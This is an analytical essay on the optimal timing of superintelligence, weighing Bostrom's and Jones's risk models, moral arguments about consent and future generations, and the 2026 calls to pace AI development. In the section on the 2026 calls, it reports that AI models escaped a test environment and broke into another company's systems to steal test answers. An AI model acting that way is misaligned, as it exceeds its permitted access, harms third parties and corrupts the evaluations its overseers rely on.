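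The advice to hurry first and pause later depends on the burst of safety progress. If safety research went equally fast before and after the system existed, only the total delay would matter, not its timing. Bostrom gives sensible reasons for expecting a burst, but the 70 and 25 percent figures are assumptions. Building the system faster might also leave less time to prepare good tests for it.

In another version of the model, people can test a system before launch and adjust the delay to the results. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so the tests can identify a very risky system but can hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent.

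Bostrom does not treat any of this as a policy recommendation. A badly run pause could push the work into secret military projects or less careful countries. Computer hardware could keep improving during the pause, leading to a sudden jump when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. A pause by the leading company avoids some of these problems because it ends when rivals catch up, but it may last only a few months.

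### How accepted risk varies with wealth and age

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American, and 13 to someone who consumes twice as much. At 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the richer person would want to stop at once, while the poorer one would want to continue until their consumption had more than tripled.

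This assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. A poor person who expects the owners of machines to receive most of the gain has much less reason to take the risk.

The formula also fails for very poor people. With γ = 2, it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, the threshold is about $11,000. This is wrong, since people living on far less try hard to stay alive. Jones's point that poorer people have more reason to accept risk for the sake of growth is plausible, but the formula cannot show how much risk the world's poorest people would accept.

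Age matters for a similar reason. If people discount the future by 3 percent and expect life after launch to be no better than today, someone with ten years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk up to 76 percent. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 34 percent. Young people can also wait for a safer launch, which many old or ill people would not live to see.

Concern for relatives reduces this difference. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and her grandchildren may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

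Giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, sick and poor have the least to lose. A later launch would be favoured if people gain little from living beyond about 70, because the young would then be risking the years that matter most. Bostrom rejects this view of old age, partly because old people do not seem to share it. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

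### Extinction as many single deaths

In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse and says that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk. If a tenth of the population died, the survivors could have children and rebuild, but extinction would leave no one to do so.

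An online commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar objection to the 97 percent threshold. In Bostrom's simple model, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is exactly as good as killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that trade monstrous, and a 97 percent chance of extinction seems even worse.

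Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy rises at risks of up to 97 percent, not that such a risk is acceptable, and that it leaves out considerations the later models include. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. The reply corrects a common misreading, but the commenter's example still shows that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such decisions on its own.

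The same commenter tested how the best delay would change if people cared a little about future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for people now alive is eight months, and they can expect to live 1,120 more years. If they were willing to give up 10 percent of those years to make humanity's survival more likely, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. This would lower the risk at launch from about 19 to 6 percent, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 more years.

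This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the short delays as practical advice. Close to the best launch date, waiting longer harms people now alive very little but greatly lowers the risk of extinction, so even a weak concern for the future justifies a longer delay.

Delay can also endanger humanity as a whole, since nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy it before superintelligence arrived. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 essay, weighs this danger against that of launching AGI. It finds that launching with a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. The essay therefore warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the overall danger, presumably because some actors would respond by launching sooner.

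### Assumptions about death, medicine and time

Both models set the value of death at zero. Jones argues that this is a harmless choice of units because only the difference between living and dying affects the result. That is correct as long as every failure means death, but several commenters on Bostrom's paper worry about a future in which a few people, or the machines themselves, keep everyone else in permanent misery. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as a successful future would be good, the 97 percent threshold would fall to 49 percent, even without discounting.

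The threshold also assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If only 1 percent of people did, the other 99 percent would share the danger without gaining anything. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would then be about 54 years, and the threshold would be 25 percent.

Bostrom agrees with critics that the 1,400-year figure is somewhat arbitrary, but it matters little once people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, increasing it to a billion years raises the threshold only from 44 to 45 percent.

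Other commenters asked why Bostrom did not make anti-ageing medicine without superintelligence a central part of the analysis, since it would give people the main benefit without the main danger. Bostrom does model a large fall in mortality before launch. In one scenario with a 50 percent starting risk, it lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer but says it has been slow so far. The same objection applies to Jones's 29 percent, nearly all of which comes from longer life. If medical research could halve mortality without dangerous AI, the extra growth alone would justify only a small risk.

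Consulting the timing model every year would not postpone the launch forever, even if the average person always has 40 years left. The recommended delay depends on the current risk, which falls while people wait, and they launch when it reaches the threshold. If safety research makes less progress than expected, the launch still happens, but later than planned.

A more serious problem with Jones's first model is that growth and danger stay constant for as long as the AI runs. The danger might be greatest when machines first surpass people, then fall sharply or become permanent. Growth and danger also probably rise together, so raising *g* in the formula without raising δ may be unrealistic.

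### Houlden's extension and spending on safety

Jones's first model also compares AI with no growth at all. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of the paper, which Bostrom describes briefly, adds growth without AI and safety progress from pausing or investing. Houlden has since corrected the code, so any results quoted from the original version need checking.

Jones's rule can be adjusted for the growth that would happen without AI. If incomes would grow by 2 percent a year anyway, AI that brings 10 percent growth adds 8 percentage points. At a 1 percent yearly risk, the planner should then stop when a year of life is worth 8 years of consumption instead of 10. With logarithmic utility, that happens when consumption is about seven times today's level, compared with 55 times in the original example.

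Jones later studied how much to spend on reducing the risk. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a set of slides for a talk, Jones (2025) begins with the Covid pandemic, when the United States in effect spent about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If the risk from AI is at least that large, a similar effort might be worthwhile.

Using the value of a statistical life gives a similar figure. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per capita. Spread over 20 years, this is about 5 percent of GDP a year. The estimate includes only people alive today, so concern for future generations would raise it.

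But it also assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. To allow for spending that works less well, Jones derives a formula for *s*, the share of output that should go to safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of future life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones puts the value of future life, again measured in years of consumption, at 180 or more. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so people should spend about 1.8 percent of output on safety.

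Jones presents 1.8 percent as the result of using the smallest plausible numbers, but nobody has measured how effective safety spending is. If its effectiveness were 0.001, the result would be 0.18 percent. If its effectiveness were 0.01 but the risk were 10 percent, the result would be about 15 percent. The formula is most useful for showing that even fairly ineffective spending can be worthwhile when so many lives are at stake.

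Jones thinks it is easy to justify spending at least a third of 1 percent of American GDP, or about $100 billion, on reducing the risk from AI. AI companies would probably spend too little on their own, because they compete with each other and would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Jones therefore asks whether governments should tax AI chips and use the revenue to subsidise safety research.

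## Moral arguments on whether the gains must be pursued

Even if a gamble on AI would lengthen people's lives on average, it doesn't follow that anyone has a duty to take it. A lottery ticket with excellent odds may be a sensible purchase, but no one is obliged to buy it. People who say that humanity must pursue the gains need to explain who has to act, who could fairly complain if they didn't, and why this duty outweighs the duty not to endanger others.

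### What a duty would require

Philosophers call the duty to help others the duty of beneficence. The philosopher Peter Singer gave its best-known defence in 1972. He argued that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. He concluded that we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, however far away the victims are. In Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the philosopher Agnes Callard recalls trying this argument on her nine-year-old son. He insisted on giving his life savings of about $50 to Oxfam, and was appalled that she would not do the same.

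Singer's principle does not create a duty to launch a technology that might kill everyone, because the lives it endangers matter as much as those it could save. Most people also think that the duty not to harm is stricter than the duty to help. For example, someone may refuse to give a stranger a kidney, but nobody may take a kidney by force to save the stranger's life. So the benefits of the technology would have to be large enough to justify endangering people who have not agreed to the risk.

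It is also unclear who would have the duty. One researcher leaving the field would hardly affect when the technology arrives, and if one company stopped, its rivals would probably continue. Governments are the most plausible candidates, because they can fund, restrict or forbid the work. But each government answers mainly to its own citizens, while a catastrophe would kill people everywhere. People who are sick or poor now have the clearest claim to help. It is much more controversial whether anyone can owe something to people who will exist only if we act.

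### Deaths and poverty during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, tens of millions more people might die for each year it is delayed. The number would be lower at first, because new treatments need trials and take years to reach everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Any delay that turned out to be unnecessary would put millions of families in the same position.

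Many philosophers also think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. On this view, a year of life for someone who will otherwise die young counts for more than a year for someone who will live to 90. Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for an early launch. Although poor countries have younger populations, people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. They would therefore lose fewer years in a catastrophe, and they are more likely to die waiting for a later launch.

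The result depends on how we decide who is worse off. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill both at 30. There is only one dose of a medicine that would let either live to 50. If people are better off the longer they have already lived, the 10-year-old should get it. Bostrom finds this implausible and thinks their claims are about equal, because both would otherwise die at 30. That seems right, and it means old people do not lose their claim to treatment merely because they have already lived many years.

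But giving priority to the worst off is a reason to gamble only if nothing safer would help them as much. It also counts against sacrificing much today for future wealth, since future people will probably be richer than we are even without AI. Joshua Kim, who studies higher education, similarly asks in Cato Unbound why he should support policies that make his already richer grandchildren even richer.

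### Cowen's case for growth

In his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*, Tyler Cowen argues for pursuing growth because it compounds. If American growth had been one percentage point a year lower between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been only about as rich as Mexicans. Two extra points a year triple income in about 55 years. AIER summarises the thesis as a moral imperative to raise growth, because differences in growth rates outweigh nearly everything else over the long run.

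Policies that help some people and hurt others are hard to judge. Cowen argues that this difficulty hardly matters when the differences in wealth are large, since almost everyone would have a better life in today's Denmark than in the Denmark of 1930. So if a policy leads to a much richer society, we can call it good without weighing each winner against each loser.

Cowen's concept of wealth goes beyond GDP to include leisure and a healthy environment. He calls it "Wealth Plus" and defines it as the total value produced over a period (quoted in Schwarz 2019). He also refuses to treat people's well-being as less important because it lies in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, one life today would count as much as about 370 lives 200 years from now, which is hard to defend. Cowen holds that some human rights are absolute, so a government may not violate them even to raise growth.

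The Cato Institute's review of Tyler Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* objects that there is no single "we" who can choose a path of growth. It cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining everyone's rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Cowen has a good reply when nearly everyone gains, because there is then little disagreement to resolve. But the reply fails when pursuing growth risks extinction, because people who all prefer a rich future to a poor one may still disagree bitterly about what risk to take to reach it.

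Callard raises a different problem, that nobody can foresee what their actions will do for people a thousand years from now. Cowen accepts this and recommends investing in good institutions, which should help in many possible futures. He says his greatest worry is that progress might not last, in which case the enduring benefits would be an illusion.

Cowen's imperative is to pursue *sustainable* growth, so it is a poor argument for risking extinction. Physical limits eventually slow any economy, so AI would mostly make great wealth arrive sooner. If it arrived a century sooner, humanity would gain a century of higher living standards, while extinction would take away every century after that. Someone who refuses to discount the future, as Cowen does, should care far more about avoiding extinction. The rights he treats as absolute might also forbid taking the risk, but he deliberately leaves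 their scope open.

### From the cost of delay to the priority of safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) applies this reasoning on a cosmic scale. It begins with the observation that stars are shining on empty space, and that an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support good lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10<sup>23</sup> could live there at once. With lifespans of a century, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that settlement is delayed. If minds could run on computers, the number would be far higher.

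At this point it looks as though a utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, should speed up technology at almost any cost. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because a delay loses only a little of the available time, while extinction loses all of it. In simplified form,

expected value = *P* × (*T* − *D*)

where *P* is the chance that humanity survives to settle the stars, *T* is the number of years for which they will be usable, and *D* is the delay. Raising *P* by one percentage point adds about 0.01 × *T*. The delay costs *P* × *D*. If *T* is a billion years and *P* is close to 1, the two are equal when *D* is 10 million years. Bostrom accordingly puts the value of a one-point reduction in existential risk at more than 10 million years of delay. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chances by more than one in 100 million.

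The size of the future doesn't affect the comparison between delay and extinction. More stars or more people per star would increase the loss from each in the same proportion. That is why an argument that starts from the enormous loss caused by delay ends with the advice to minimise existential risk. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from delay, but writers now usually use it to mean what humanity would lose by failing.

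The 10 million years is not a forecast of how long anyone should wait. Other dangers, such as nuclear war, would continue in the meantime. Never developing the technology would also count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose most of its potential. People should therefore choose the path with the lowest total risk and hardly care how long it takes.

Anyone who thinks that more good lives make the world better, and that it doesn't matter when those lives are lived, will reach a similar conclusion, even if they aren't a full utilitarian. But the numbers are so large that they can outweigh every other moral consideration. In a later paper, Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Taken literally, this could justify terrible sacrifices by people alive today for a reduction in risk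 too small to measure.

### Eight months or 29 years

*Astronomical Waste* takes an impersonal view, on which the lives of possible future people count even if our choices decide whether they exist. On a person-affecting view, an act is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. This excludes most people in the distant future, because a policy as large as launching superintelligence changes when couples meet and conceive, and within a few generations almost everyone born will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. Likewise, if humanity dies out in 2040, nobody will exist in 2200 for whom extinction was worse.

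Bostrom's 2003 paper considered what a person-affecting view implies. If nobody alive today will live to benefit from settling space, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts about 40 years from each living person's life. That would be a disaster comparable to world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not overriding. If people now alive might live long enough to benefit, they have a great deal to gain both from humanity surviving and from technology advancing quickly. Bostrom concluded that someone who holds this view has to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

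The best time to launch superintelligence can depend heavily on whether we count only people now alive or all future lives equally. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk of extinction, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. For people now alive, the best delay in Bostrom's timing model is eight months. If all future lives count equally, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the launch risk by more than it adds in risk from other dangers. If we assume for illustration that those dangers have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, the best delay is about 29 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 1 percent.

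The longer delay raises humanity's overall chance of survival from about 81 to 96 percent. At today's rate of 62 million deaths a year, about 1.8 billion people would die during the wait. (If the yearly risk from other dangers were 1 percent, the best delay would be eight years.) Both answers use the same facts about AI, so engineering evidence could not settle which is right.

Both views, in their pure form, have implications that are hard to accept. If everyone became infertile tomorrow but lived out a happy life, someone with a strict person-affecting view could regret only the effects on those already alive, such as the grief of people who wanted children. Most of us would think that something far worse had happened. The opposing view implies that a child's life counts for almost nothing compared with the lives of people who may live in another galaxy, and few parents would accept that.

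Public opinion does not clearly support either view. The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found in 2019 that most people, when simply asked, did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of humanity. Many more did when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

A mixed view seems more reasonable than either extreme, and it favours more caution than the eight-month figure implies. In the timing model, living people lose little by waiting somewhat past the date that is best for them, while humanity's chances improve a lot. Many living people also want humanity to continue after them, and a person-affecting view that counts what people want, as well as how long and how well they live, should include that wish.

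### Häggström's criticism and Bostrom's defence

In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for speed in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reckless. Häggström had long admired Bostrom as a leading thinker on existential risk and was shocked that the paper counts only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges that the paper leaves the impersonal view for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom argue for haste and still deny having recommended it, and that the later work may come too late.

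Häggström's second complaint is that the calculations measure how long and how well people live but mostly ignore what they want. He thinks most ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but a plausible one. Overruling them on the grounds that they had misjudged their own interests would be extreme paternalism.

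Häggström's third complaint is that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. He considers it too strict to require every person on Earth to agree, which would amount to a ban. He asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom answered similar criticism in an online discussion of the paper. He said he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, or one party in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories each have some influence over a decision. He argues that it helps to study such a complicated question one part at a time. He had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective, and philosophers often work out what follows from a theory without accepting it. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their living citizens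 than on distant generations.

This is a good defence of the method. The charge that Bostrom abandoned his earlier position is weak, because the 2003 paper drew the same distinction and reached a similar result for each view. Häggström's own worry has changed since his 2016 book, in which he was uneasy that politicians might take Bostrom's calculations about the far future literally. He now fears that they will act on a calculation that leaves out the far future.

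The defence is less convincing about how the paper presents its results. The paper states without qualification that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, but the comparison holds only if one counts just the people alive now. A reader who remembers only that line will come away with a conclusion that Bostrom says he does not hold.

### Surgery on everyone at once

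Bostrom's comparison of a dangerous launch to heart surgery is a useful reminder that everyone alive today will eventually die even if the launch never happens.

But a heart patient chooses to have the operation. A closer comparison is a surgeon who operates on an entire town overnight, without asking, because the average resident stands to gain. The town includes healthy children as well as dying old people. The surgeon has never performed the operation, so nobody knows the success rate, and will become extremely rich if it works. If it fails, everyone in the town will die, leaving no descendants. Most people would want the police to stop this surgeon, even if the operation would raise the average resident's life expectancy.

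On consent, Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the odds can help whoever decides. That is fair, but humanity has no agreed way to decide, and at present the choice lies largely with a few companies and the governments that regulate them. Doctors sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and would die before waking up, but people today are able to give or refuse consent, and there is time to ask them.

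The limited evidence suggests that the public would not consent to the development of superhuman AI for now. In a 2025 American poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, 64 percent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none at all. Only 5 percent favoured the present pace of development. A campaign group's poll of one country can't establish what people worldwide think, and opinions could change if people saw cures arriving. Still, the results make it hard to claim that the public has tacitly agreed to this development.

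Majority consent would not solve everything. It would be wrong for six people in a lifeboat to vote to gamble with the lives of the other four, and future generations cannot vote. Still, governments have to make some decisions for everyone, such as whether to go to war, and a public decision that later governments can revisit is much easier to justify than a private one.

### Rights against imposed risk

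Many people believe that everyone has a right not to be killed, and that this right also limits how much others may endanger them. The protection cannot be absolute, because a driver slightly endangers every pedestrian on the route, and a rule against all such risks would forbid nearly everything.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that we may expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly fits, because most people benefit from roads, most impose about as much risk as they bear, and the yearly danger to each is small. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. In expected deaths, a 1 percent risk of extinction from AI equals about 70 years of road accidents happening at once. Hardly anyone imposes a comparable risk on AI developers in return, and whether the gains would reach everyone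 depends on political choices not yet made.

The usual reply is that forgoing the technology also imposes deaths. If a government forbids a company to build something that would have cured cancer, people who die of cancer can say the government took away their chance of a cure. The ban resembles forcibly keeping a surgeon away from a patient, which we would condemn. A scientist who retires before finding a cure is different, because we don't normally think patients have a right to the scientist's labour.

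This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks a ban does no harm, but it doesn't show that governments must allow the risk. Governments already keep new drugs off the market until trials show they are safe enough, although some patients die waiting. Stopping a rescue can also be right when it endangers others. In a case devised by the British philosopher Philippa Foot, a driver hurrying to save five people can reach them only by running over someone trapped on the road. The driver may not do this, even though the five will die.

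AI differs from Foot's case because most of the people at risk could also benefit. A risk is easier to justify when it improves the prospects of each person who bears it, as with a vaccine that very rarely causes serious harm. An early launch of AI might improve the prospects of a 90-year-old with heart disease, but it is much less likely to improve those of a healthy ten-year-old, who can wait for a safer launch. As long as many people would be better off waiting, the average gain is not enough to answer their objection.

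### Ending poverty without the gamble

Existing wealth is enough to end most extreme poverty, though ending it is one of the most common reasons for wanting faster growth. The World Bank estimates that about 800 million people live below its lowest poverty line, $3.00 a day. Giving each of them the full $3.00, as if they had no income, would cost about $880 billion a year, or roughly half of 1 percent of world income. The actual bill would be even smaller, because that figure is in dollars adjusted for the lower prices in poor countries. Money would not reach everyone, especially in war zones, and money alone would not build good hospitals. Superintelligence might not solve these problems of politics and organisation either.

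Cowen opposes redistribution when it slows growth, for instance when high taxes discourage investment or poor people lose benefits as they earn more. He supports it when it helps growth, citing programmes against malnutrition. His argument gives little reason to reject a transfer of half a percent of income, because a transfer that small would not slow growth much and better-fed children become more productive adults.

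Redistribution could not give everyone a rich country's living standards. Even if world income had been divided equally in 2016, each person would have received little more than a quarter of the American average. But redistribution can reduce poverty, while it cannot cure dementia or slow ageing, so poverty is a weaker argument for the gamble than illness is. A rich country that will not spend half a percent of its income on ending extreme poverty also has little standing to risk everyone's life in the name of the poor.

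Safer medical research could play a similar role for the sick. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that, without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Humanity could then wait 50 years for safer AI, and fewer people would die than in a ten-year wait at current death rates. Nobody knows whether such medicine is possible that soon, but anyone moved by the 170,000 daily deaths has as much reason to fund this research as to hurry AI.

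### Whether waiting keeps options open

People who wait can still launch later, but nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone. When one choice is permanent and more information is coming, there is usually some value in waiting, even if the gamble looks slightly favourable today.

Waiting is also permanent for those who die in the meantime, so it doesn't keep every person's options open, even if it does so for humanity as a whole. It may close some of humanity's options too, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped. An international agreement might lead to secret cheating or to conflict over accusations of cheating. Enforcing it could require surveillance powerful enough to push countries towards totalitarianism. If better AI could have helped to defend against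 the dangers from existing AI, a pause would also prolong those dangers.

These are good reasons to design a delay carefully, and some also apply to racing ahead, which can lead to war or a concentration of power too. A delay is most valuable when people use it to learn something, such as whether a system has hidden goals, and say beforehand what result would end it, because otherwise it mainly postpones the same decision.

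### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, because no company can slow down alone without falling behind less careful rivals. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, includes the phrase "the option to buy time". This is close to the argument for keeping options open, and it does not require signatories to take a view on how much risk is acceptable.

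The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

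In his September essay, Amodei tries to respect both duties. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He therefore wants progress to continue more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, in which independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and governments would then seek a worldwide agreement. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

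Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the call. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". Both responses treat AI as a contest between countries, in which a government's duty is to its own side, and neither addresses whether it is right to endanger everyone.

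Even Amodei, who puts great weight on AI's benefits, does not claim a duty to pursue them at any risk. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed a law that would require outside testing, let the government block dangerous models, and possibly impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

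Amodei's position depends on the claim that good choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei also runs a company that profits from building AI and could benefit from a slowdown that binds its rivals. These interests don't make him wrong, but his confidence is weak evidence that the risk is low enough to impose on everyone else.

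Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Someone who thinks no one may impose such a risk without consent could support the ban until that consent is given. A ban that lasted forever would give up most of humanity's potential, by the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*, but a later Congress could repeal this one if researchers found a safe way to proceed.
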